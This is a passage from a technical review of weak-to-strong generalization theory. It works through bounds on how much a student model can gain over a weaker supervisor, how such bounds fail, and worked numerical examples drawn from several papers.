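| √2/γ | 1,414 | 0.000024 |
| √(2/γ) | 45 | 0.024 |

Even the bound with the smallest constant rarely limits the gain. A student can improve on a supervisor with a KL loss of 0.3 by at most 0.3, and the last bound is tighter than that only if the misfit is under 0.000045. These theorems rule out a large gain for a student that is almost a copy of its supervisor, but they provide very little information about any other student.

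Yao and colleagues also give a corollary without the constant or the square root, in which the gain is at most KL(F_w‖F_sw). The corollary never applies, so it can't serve as a counterpart to the projection theorems. It requires a disagreement of at least 2/γ, or 2,000, and KL cannot exceed 6.9 under their assumptions. Without the disagreement requirement, the bound is false in general. In the earlier forward-KL example with a correct probability of 0.7, the gain was 0.225, which exceeds the misfit of 0.205.

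### Agreement on the answers

Disagreement is more informative about accuracy. When a question has two possible answers and the two models give different ones, exactly one of them is right. Let D be the share of questions on which they differ, and s the share of those that the student gets right. Then

gain in accuracy = D(2s − 1)

The student's accuracy can therefore exceed its supervisor's by at most D. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it on 80% of questions, the student's accuracy is between 50% and 90%. The exact value depends on s, which requires true labels to compute.

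Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agrees with its supervisor after ordinary fine-tuning. Agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds accuracy, the student must be repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. With 80% agreement and 70% accuracy, for example, it repeats at least a third of them.

Larger students agreed with their supervisor less than smaller ones did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong, so they copied fewer of its mistakes. This surprised Burns and colleagues, since the larger students had more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels and trained on the same objective without early stopping. Agreement also declined with student size when they measured it by cross-entropy. They suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models,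 at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

Charikar and colleagues read the 2023 results as showing that the gain scales with the disagreement, and they regard their theorem as making this precise. The gain and the disagreement did rise together across student sizes, but a larger student also has a better representation, which could cause both. The confidence loss comes closer to an intervention, because it changes how a given student is trained. It substantially reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly by making them copy fewer mistakes, and in a few settings the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. But the loss also reinforced answers that the student already favoured, so the disagreement was far from random.

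The relation can also reverse within a single training run. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. Training presumably moved the student closer to the supervisor's labels throughout, so disagreement kept shrinking as accuracy rose and then fell.

When Burns and colleagues stopped training at the best point as judged by the true labels, PGR rose by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language datasets. Stopping when the student best fitted held-out weak labels recovered only about a third of that improvement on the language datasets. The best accuracy over a run is slightly inflated because it partly reflects lucky evaluations. Agreement with the supervisor therefore helps in deciding when to stop, but much less than the true labels do.

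How much a student copies its supervisor should depend on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the supervisor is wrong on a random 30% of questions, a student that recognises the right answers but cannot predict the mistakes will give each right answer a probability of 0.7. It therefore gets every question right and agrees with the supervisor on 70% of them. If the supervisor is instead wrong whenever a certain word appears, and the word appears in 30% of questions, a student whose representation includes that word can learn the mistake along with the task. It then has 70% accuracy and 100% agreement.

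Burns and colleagues note that real weak models' errors depend on the question and are much harder to handle than uniform noise. Their initial experiments with other kinds of supervisor error suggest that errors that are harder to imitate lead to larger improvements, and that the confidence loss can help even when they are easy to imitate.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given with probability 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of the mismatch. For questions with two answers, Theorem 2 in Yao and colleagues' *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* says that

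|ECE(F_sw) − ECE(F_w)| ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(F_w‖F_sw)))

This bound does not contain 1/γ, so it is small enough to be useful. If the misfit were 0.0002, the two calibration errors could differ by at most 0.014.

The theorem is not correct as stated. Suppose a supervisor answers 0.5 to every question and "yes" is right for half of them, so the supervisor is perfectly calibrated. A student that gives 0.51 to every correct answer has a misfit of 0.0002, but it is always right with only 51% confidence, so its ECE is 0.49. The proof goes wrong by comparing each prediction with the true probability for that particular question, whereas calibration compares it with the average over all questions that received the same prediction. The proof does establish that the average distance from the true probabilities cannot change by more than the bound, and in the example that distance falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

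The experiments do not depend on the proof. With GPT-2 and Pythia models on the harmlessness data, larger students tended to have a higher ECE. For a given student, ECE first fell and then rose as the supervisor grew. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which a larger supervisor may be less well calibrated but leaves less disagreement with the student. In the runs with additional epochs, the students' accuracy and ECE both fell, with ECE moving towards that of their supervisors, the smallest Pythia and GPT-2 models (0.049 and 0.042).

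ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so it can't show that large students are overconfident. A student that surpasses its supervisor may well be underconfident. Suppose the supervisor that makes random mistakes on 30% of questions assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Its accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is 0.3. Its student has 70% confidence and 100% accuracy, so its ECE is also 0.3. Comparing average confidence with accuracy would distinguish the two cases.

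### Why a lower loss need not mean higher accuracy

The calibration example also shows that loss and accuracy are only loosely connected. When the probability the student assigns to each correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.51, its accuracy goes from chance to 100%, because every prediction is now on the right side of 0.5. Its cross-entropy loss falls by only 0.02, because cross-entropy depends on how close the probability is to 1.

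A student can also have a much lower loss than its supervisor without answering any more questions correctly. Suppose the supervisor always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99, the correct probability is 0.8, and the student class contains all predictions between 0.2 and 0.8. This class is convex and contains the target, so the reverse-KL theorem applies. The student closest to the supervisor prefers the same answers but gives them the correct probability of 0.8.

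| | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of preferred answer | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The gain is 0.429, exactly equal to the misfit in reverse KL, and all of it comes from correcting the supervisor's overconfidence. This would look like a perfect success on a plot of cross-entropy gain against misfit, but it is a failure if the purpose of weak supervision is to obtain answers that the supervisor could not give. The student's accuracy can even fall, as in the example in the section on reverse KL.

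Low loss guarantees high accuracy. When each question has one correct answer, a wrong prediction gives that answer a probability of at most 0.5, so its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. The error rate is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by 0.693. If the supervisor's cross-entropy is 0.30 and the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.10, the student's is at most 0.20, so the student gets at most 29% of questions wrong. But a supervisor with a cross-entropy of 0.30 may be wrong on only 10%, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the student is more accurate.

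### Estimating the gain without true labels

Burns and colleagues list how to estimate a student's error without labels as an open question. If the assumptions of the squared-loss theorem hold for an unconstrained linear head, the misfit answers it, because it equals the gain and can be computed from the two models' predictions alone. The difficulty is knowing whether the target is realisable.

For such a head, whether or not the target is realisable, the formulas of Li and Cai reduce to

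gain = misfit − 2 × average of F*(F_w − F_sw)

The last term measures whether the part of the labels that the student failed to fit contains some of the truth. It is zero when the target is realisable. Otherwise it can be positive or negative, and it cannot be determined from any amount of unlabelled data.

Li and Cai prove this with an example in which two different targets fit everything an experimenter can observe. Each input has three independent features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent u and z but not v. The supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and the misfit is 1.

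| Target | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

With the first target, v was the part the supervisor had right, and the student lost it. With the second, the supervisor had the sign of v wrong, so leaving v out helped. Any procedure that uses only the inputs, the labels and the trained students must behave the same way in both cases, so for one of the two targets it gets the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time.

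A few true labels would be enough to estimate the gain, and they are most useful on questions where the models disagree. On questions with two answers, unlabelled data gives the disagreement rate D, so only s is missing from the formula for the gain in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of questions. A random sample of 100 labelled questions would include about ten disagreements and estimate the gain with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. Labelling 100 disagreements instead would reduce the standard error to 1 point, which would take about 1,000 labels with random sampling. This helps only where someone can produce reliable labels, even if slowly and at great expense.

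### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Li and Cai show that a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine the student's error, so the most accurate supervisor may not be the best choice. Let E be the supervisor's squared error and ε the lowest error the student could reach with true labels. For a linear head fitted by least squares, the student's error can be anywhere between ε and ε + E, depending on how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent.

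When there are several supervisors, an experimenter can also average their labels. The standard way to set the weights, borrowed from the combination of forecasts, is to minimise the error of the average. This can go badly wrong. Suppose the target is realisable and two supervisors make uncorrelated errors:

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Part that the student inherits | 0.01 | 0.20 |

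The weights that minimise the error of the averaged labels are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and they give the student an error of 0.128. The best weights for the student are about 0.95 and 0.05, which give an error of 0.0095, less than a thirteenth as large. Li and Cai prove that the ratio of the two errors can be arbitrarily large after subtracting the unavoidable error ε. The absolute difference stays bounded because a weighted average cannot pass on more error than the worst supervisor would.

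Measuring how often supervisors agree doesn't solve the problem, because an error they all share doesn't affect their disagreements. In the example with features u, z and v, Li and Cai add a second supervisor that gives −2u + z − v. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 for one target and the reverse for the other. Without labels, equal weights are the safest choice, but they add 0.25 to the squared error for either target.

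If we knew that the target was realisable, we could determine the gain under each supervisor from the misfit, but we would not know enough to choose the weights. The gain compares a student with its own supervisor. Choosing the weights requires comparing students with each other, which depends on how well the target matches the directions in which they differ.

With m supervisors, however, there are at most m − 1 such unknown directions, even if the student's representation has thousands of dimensions. Li and Cai show that this number governs how many true labels the choice requires. It can shrink further if the experimenter knows exactly how the supervisors learned from the target, for example by least squares on known features, because their predictions then reveal part of the target. In the plots accompanying the theorems, the extra error from choosing the wrong weights tracks the number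 of unresolved directions.

These results assume squared loss and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. This covers heads trained on a frozen representation with fixed settings, even with a weight penalty or early stopping. It excludes full fine-tuning, where the labels can also change the representation and therefore what the student inherits.

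## Conditions on the data and the features

For a linear head and a realisable target under squared loss, the gain equals the misfit, but measuring the misfit requires training the student. Other theories start from the data or the two models' features and derive when a student will correct its supervisor's errors and when it will copy them.

### Neighbours with correct labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study supervisors that can be as crude as a keyword rule. (This is a different Lang from the one whose group compared losses on Qwen-14B.) Their supervisor gives each input one hard label or abstains. They call it pseudolabel correction when the student is more accurate than the labels it trained on, and coverage expansion when the student also does well on inputs where the supervisor abstained, which were not in its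 training data.

Both effects depend on neighbourhoods, such as all the paraphrases of a film review. A student is robust at an input if it gives every neighbour the same answer as the input. If a wrongly labelled review has correctly labelled paraphrases, a student that is robust at that review can match the wrong label only by disagreeing with the correct labels on the paraphrases.

Among all inputs with the same correct answer, let α be the share that the supervisor labels wrongly, which must be below one half. Consider any set of correctly labelled inputs that some student in the class answers correctly and robustly. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, whenever such a set makes up a share u > q of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours include more than a share c·u of the wrongly labelled ones.

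Suppose positive reviews come in groups of five paraphrases, all neighbours of one another, and the supervisor labels four in each group correctly and one wrongly. Then α is 0.2, and expansion holds for every c below 1. A robust student must give all five paraphrases in a group the same label. The correct label matches four of the supervisor's five, so the robust student that best fits the supervisor's labels gets every review right.

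The general bound comes from counting. Let the student be right on a share g of the correctly labelled inputs and a share b of the wrongly labelled ones, and let D be the share of all labels that it contradicts. With two possible answers,

error = (1 − α)(1 − g) + α(1 − b)

D = (1 − α)(1 − g) + αb

and therefore

error = D + α(1 − 2b)

This holds for any student. Expansion adds a lower limit on b. If the student is robust everywhere, it is also right on the neighbours of the inputs it gets right, so b ≥ cg as long as g exceeds q. Eliminating g and b gives

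error ≤ (D − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2αc′), where c′ = c / (1 − α + αc)

In the example, c′ approaches 1 and D is 0.2, so the bound approaches zero, the student's actual error. If the student got one group in ten wrong, D would be 0.26 and the bound would be 0.1, again the actual error. Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives a simpler but looser bound, error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c), which is 0.1 for the best student. Both bounds have an extra term for inputs where the student is not robust. Another version requires only that the student agree with most neighbours of most inputs.

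This bound gets worse as the student disagrees more with the supervisor, whereas the misfit theorems subtract that disagreement from the supervisor's error. In the misfit theorems, the disagreement is the smallest that the student class allows. In this bound, c and α already account for the disagreement that robustness requires, and any further disagreement counts as error.

The student fails when the supervisor's mistakes cluster. Suppose every label is correct in eight of ten groups, and three of the five labels are wrong in each of the other two. The supervisor's error is now only 0.12. The best-fitting robust student follows the majority label in each group, so it gets both bad groups entirely wrong and its error is 0.20. The correct labels in the eight good groups have no wrongly labelled neighbours, so c is zero, and the bound is D + α = 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20.

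### The check on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the condition on IMDb reviews. Their supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often, and abstained if the counts were equal. The student was a linear head on SentenceBERT, a network that turns text into vectors. They generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and with GPT-4. Finding the set with the worst expansion is intractable, so they trained students on different samples and took the smallest expansion they observed.

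| True class | Expansion c | Supervisor's error α | Disagreement D | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student corrected the supervisor on negative reviews and did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones, as the bounds suggest. The published bounds match the formula for a student that is robust on every input. This assumption matters little for negative reviews, because the full bound stays below 0.11 unless the student lacks robustness on about a quarter of the inputs.

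This test covers one rule on one dataset, and the search may have missed sets with worse expansion. Measuring c and α also requires true labels, so the condition is more useful for explaining an improvement than for predicting one.

For coverage expansion, the unlabelled inputs must have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled inputs. If each group in the example also contained some unlabelled paraphrases, the robust student would give them the group's answer. On the IMDb reviews where the supervisor abstained, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The bounds on these errors were 37% and 33%, respectively.

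### Students with different features

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies why a student improves on its supervisor even when both models can represent the task well. In the setting it analyzes, the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in the true labels it trained on, and the student removes the part of that noise that its features cannot express.

Both models are linear heads on frozen features, fitted by least squares. The supervisor trains on n examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ², and then labels N inputs for the student. The result depends on three properties of the features:

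- The supervisor's intrinsic dimension, d_w, is the number of independent directions in which its features vary.
- The student's intrinsic dimension is d_s. Earlier work found that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer dimensions for a task.
- The overlap, k, measures how many directions the two models share. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so it is zero for unrelated features and at most the smaller of d_w and d_s.

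For Gaussian features, Dong and colleagues calculate the part of each model's error that comes from label noise:

supervisor's variance = σ² · d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student's variance = σ² / (n − d_w − 1) · [k + (d_s / N)(d_w − k)]

Each of the supervisor's d_w directions contributes the same amount of variance, σ²/(n − d_w − 1). In the k shared directions, the student can represent the error and reproduces it in full, however many labels it gets. In the other d_w − k directions, the error acts like random noise in the student's training labels. Fitting d_s weights to N labels reproduces a fraction d_s/N of that noise, so this contribution to the student's error vanishes as N grows.

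Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two ways to recognise the brand of a car. A supervisor that uses the shape of the body makes errors about body shapes. Those errors average out for a student that uses the logo, because they are unrelated to the logo.

In their simulations, the student had 100 dimensions and the supervisor 200, with an overlap of 10 or 90. With n = 401, the supervisor's variance is exactly σ². The formula then gives the student these variances, in multiples of σ²:

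| Weak labels N | Overlap 10 | Overlap 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | 0.45 |

With 100 weak labels, the student can fit every label exactly, so it does no better than its supervisor. The formula measures the student's error on its training inputs, and its error on new inputs would be higher. A strong model trained on the supervisor's 401 true labels would have a variance of 0.33. With enough weak labels, the student outperforms that model at an overlap of 10 but not at 90. The simulations showed the same pattern.

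The formula also gives the misfit. With unlimited weak labels and a target that both models can represent, it is σ²(d_w − k)/(n − d_w − 1), or 0.95σ² at an overlap of 10 and 0.55σ² at 90. Increasing the misfit by lowering the overlap makes the student itself more accurate, but increasing it by adding noise to the supervisor does not.

If the student cannot represent the target exactly, the lowest error it can achieve, ρ_s, weakens the guarantee. The bounds in the paper imply that the gain is at least the reduction in variance minus ρ_s. More true labels or less noise reduce the variance but not ρ_s, so the guarantee can disappear. When Dong and colleagues lowered the noise until it was comparable to the models' approximation errors, some students did not outperform their supervisors.

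The evidence from real features is weaker. Dong and colleagues trained heads to estimate age from photographs of faces, using one CLIP student and five ResNet supervisors, and report that larger discrepancies led to better students. But the models' feature vectors had different lengths, so they compared the two sets of directions after a random rotation. The expected result is d_s·d_w divided by the longer feature length, whatever the models have learned, so the comparison cannot show whether they use the same information. Correlating the two models' features on the same photographs would be a better test. Dong and colleagues also cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found across many models that students improved less when they were similar to their supervisors.

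### Students that could copy but do not

A student that can represent its supervisor copies it when given unlimited labels and training. Several theories show that such a student can still improve on its supervisor when labels or training time are limited.

In a simple example from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the target y has variance 1. The supervisor receives √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is random noise, while the student receives y itself. Both also have many weak noise features that let them memorise training labels. For η = 0.6, the supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y plus noise of variance 0.24, so its squared error is 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.40. The student learns 0.6y, so its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16.

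The student fits its training labels almost perfectly, so its misfit on those inputs is close to zero. On new inputs, the memorised noise has almost no effect and the misfit is 0.24, which equals the gain. An experimenter who uses misfit to estimate gain should therefore measure misfit on inputs the student has not trained on.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) proves a more extreme result in a classification setting. Both models have far more features than examples and fit every label exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. The correct label depends on the sign of the input's component along one hidden direction, which the student's features emphasise more than the supervisor's do. Under certain scalings, the supervisor's accuracy tends to 50%, but the student goes from random guessing to perfect accuracy as the number of weak labels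 grows. In some regimes, a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's few true labels also does no better than guessing.

This shows that very poor labels can be enough, but only in the limit of infinitely many examples and features, and only if the student's features already favour the right direction. With too few weak labels, the student does no better than chance.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds a similar boundary for small convolutional networks. The data contain easy and hard patterns, and some examples contain both. When labels are scarce, overfitting is harmless if

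n · p² · v⁴ / (s⁴ · d)

exceeds a constant, where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of examples with both patterns, v the strength of the hard pattern, s the noise level and d the dimension. Below another constant, overfitting is harmful, although training still drives the loss close to zero. If half as many examples contain both patterns, the student needs four times as many labels.

### Stopping before the errors

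A student can also improve by stopping early, if it learns the target faster than it learns the supervisor's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses this in networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained output layer. The two models differ only in width. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and fits the true target as well as it can with them, while the student is infinitely wide. The student starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's predictions with squared loss.

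The student learns each component of the labels at a rate ψ that depends on the component, so after time t it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of that component. Suppose the target is a single component of size 1 with rate 1. The supervisor's labels contain 0.9 of the target, plus errors of total variance 0.09 in components with rate 0.01, so the supervisor's squared error is 0.10.

| Training time | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
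|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | −0.900 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | −0.086 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| 500 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The misfit falls throughout, while the gain rises and then falls. The best student is almost ten times as accurate as its supervisor, but it cannot recover the 0.1 of the target missing from the labels, so its error stays above 0.1² = 0.01.

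This limit holds more generally. Medvedev and colleagues (2025), who introduced this setup, proved that the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's when the target has size 1. Oliveira and Paquette derive the same limit from formulas that approximate the errors of large networks. They also show that stopping training at the right time reaches the limit, up to a constant factor, if the target is a spherical harmonic, a polynomial-like pattern of one fixed degree. For example, with d input dimensions, a degree-2 target and a supervisor with d³ neurons, the supervisor's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². For the networks themselves, the result depends on the formulas being accurate, which is unproved but supported by their simulations.

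The student does not improve comparably if the supervisor has too few neurons to learn the target. A target with parts of several degrees can also prevent the full improvement, because the student learns some parts more slowly, and by the time it has learned them it has also learned the supervisor's errors. The right time to stop training depends on the target, and an experimenter without true labels does not know when that is.

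Moniri and Hassani, whose work Oliveira and Paquette summarise, study a related effect in ridge regression, where a penalty on large weights acts like early stopping. A student with a better-chosen penalty can outperform its supervisor, especially if the student's features align with the target. But shrinking labels that were already right adds error, as in the earlier example of a student that halves every label.

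### What pre-training contributes

The linear theories assume the model already has good features. Two papers from 2026 instead study networks that must still learn a feature during fine-tuning, and examine what pre-training must provide.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with a single hidden direction. The output for an input x is f(v·x), where f is a known nonlinear function and v is a direction of length 1. The target, the supervisor and the student all have this form and differ only in their directions. The student trains with squared loss on a number of examples proportional to the input dimension. Because f has no linear or quadratic trend, a student far from the target direction gets almost no signal from the gradient.

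A student that starts from a random direction makes no progress in high dimensions, even with true labels. It therefore performs worse than any supervisor whose direction has a fixed positive correlation with the target's. Yao and colleagues adapt this result from earlier work. They model pre-training as finding the direction in which the unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the target's, the student starts in a region where training can improve it.

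Let e be the student's distance from the target direction. In that region, the gradient's pull towards the target is at least μe² − φe, where μ describes the curvature of the true loss and φ bounds how much the weak labels can distort the gradient. The pull is guaranteed to be positive only while e is larger than φ/μ. Yao and colleagues conclude that the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

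This inequality does not always establish that the student outperforms its supervisor. The supervisor has zero loss and zero gradient on its own labels. If its direction lies inside the region, substituting it into the inequality shows that φ/μ is at least the supervisor's distance from the target, so the inequality cannot guarantee that the student gets any closer. It can guarantee an improvement only when the supervisor lies outside the region and its labels distort the gradient very little inside it. For three example functions, Yao and colleagues can prove a region extending only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the target, although in simulations it reached about 50 degrees.

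They also tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pre-training of Pythia and OLMo language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, but students from later checkpoints began to succeed. Success also correlated with how clearly the models represented concepts as linear directions. This supports the claim that pre-training matters in practice, but many things improve during pre-training, so it is weak evidence for the theorem's particular mechanism.

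*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a reward model that combines several tasks. The true reward is a sum of functions, each depending on one direction in the input. The student's pre-training has identified a small subspace containing the direction for each task, but not the exact direction. The supervisor is a small network that has already learned one task almost perfectly.

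The student provably finds the direction for that task after about s^(3/2) examples, where s is the dimension of the subspace, regardless of the full input dimension d. For d = 10,000 and s = 100, this is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same kind of estimate, training the supervisor takes about 10 billion examples if the task is a polynomial pattern of degree 4. The student needs fewer examples because it generates its own training inputs, nearly all of them within the right subspace, and because it trains on a nonlinear transformation of the supervisor's scores.

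The student outperforms its supervisor on the total reward because it keeps its knowledge of the other tasks, which the supervisor never had. This requires the other tasks to have enough neurons of their own. The theorem does not show that the student surpasses its supervisor on the supervisor's own task, because the accuracy it guarantees for the student's direction is never better than the supervisor's.

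Awano and Suzuki contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward for the one task, and they prove that such fine-tuning makes the student forget other tasks with similar directions. But the comparison also replaces the student's own inputs with general ones and removes the transformation, so it does not show that weak labels prevent forgetting. A student trained on true labels with the same inputs might remember just as much.

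### Misleading cues and changed data

A student with richer features can do worse if those features include the cue that misleads its supervisor. Suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1, and the supervisor repeats a cue that matches the answer 90% of the time. A linear student that sees both the cue and the true feature, which always equals the answer, copies the cue and is also right 90% of the time. A student that sees only the true feature learns to predict 0.8 times that feature's value, which has the right sign on every input. If the cue is unrelated to the answer in new data, the first student's accuracy drops to 50%, while the second student is still always right.

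Lang and colleagues give a similar example with their keyword rule. A student that counts words can fit the labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but it then corrects no mistakes and learns nothing about reviews that contain neither word. The SentenceBERT student improved on negative reviews because it could not fit the rule so exactly.

A student that outperforms its supervisor on the training inputs may do worse than the supervisor when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the supervisor gives 0.9 for phrasing A and 0.5 for phrasing B, and the correct probability is 0.55 for both. Under squared loss, the student learns 0.7 for both. If the phrasings are equally common, the student's error is 0.0225 and the supervisor's is 0.0625. On phrasing B alone, the student's error is still 0.0225, but the supervisor's is 0.0025. The student is therefore worse than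 its supervisor if more than five-sixths of new questions use phrasing B. The misfit theorems compare average errors over the inputs used for training and do not guarantee an improvement on any other mixture.

### Comparing the explanations

The theories differ most in whether the student could have copied its supervisor.

| Account | Loss or measure | Why the student leaves errors behind | Could it copy the supervisor? |
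|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Share of wrong answers | It must answer neighbours alike | Not where neighbours have different labels |
| Dong and colleagues | Squared loss | It lacks some of the supervisor's features | Only if it has all of them, or few labels |
| Wu and Sahai | Exact fit with smallest weights | Its features favour the true direction | Yes |
| Oliveira and Paquette | Squared loss, stopped early | It learns the target before the errors | Yes, with longer training |
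| Yao and colleagues | Squared loss | It starts close to the target | Yes |
| Awano and Suzuki | Correlation with transformed scores | It keeps tasks that the supervisor lacks | On the supervisor's task |

Averaging out errors and being unable to represent them are often the same mechanism. A robust student cannot answer the paraphrases in a group differently, so it averages their labels. A student that relies on early stopping can represent the errors and would learn them with more training. More weak labels help the students studied by Dong and colleagues and by Wu and Sahai, but a student that would eventually copy the errors still needs early stopping.

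None of these papers compares forward and reverse KL. The bound of Lang and colleagues applies whatever loss was used to train the student, but it is based on counts of labels, whereas both directions of KL also depend on how confident the labels are. A correct majority within a group may not be enough under reverse KL, because one confident wrong label can outweigh three less confident correct ones, as in the earlier example with labels of 0.99 and 0.3.

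The variance explanation might be a reason to prefer reverse KL for classifiers. Noise in a linear supervisor's weights becomes noise in its logits, which reverse KL averages out. But a classifier trained on few examples also tends to produce logits that are too large in magnitude, and averaging them leaves the student overconfident.
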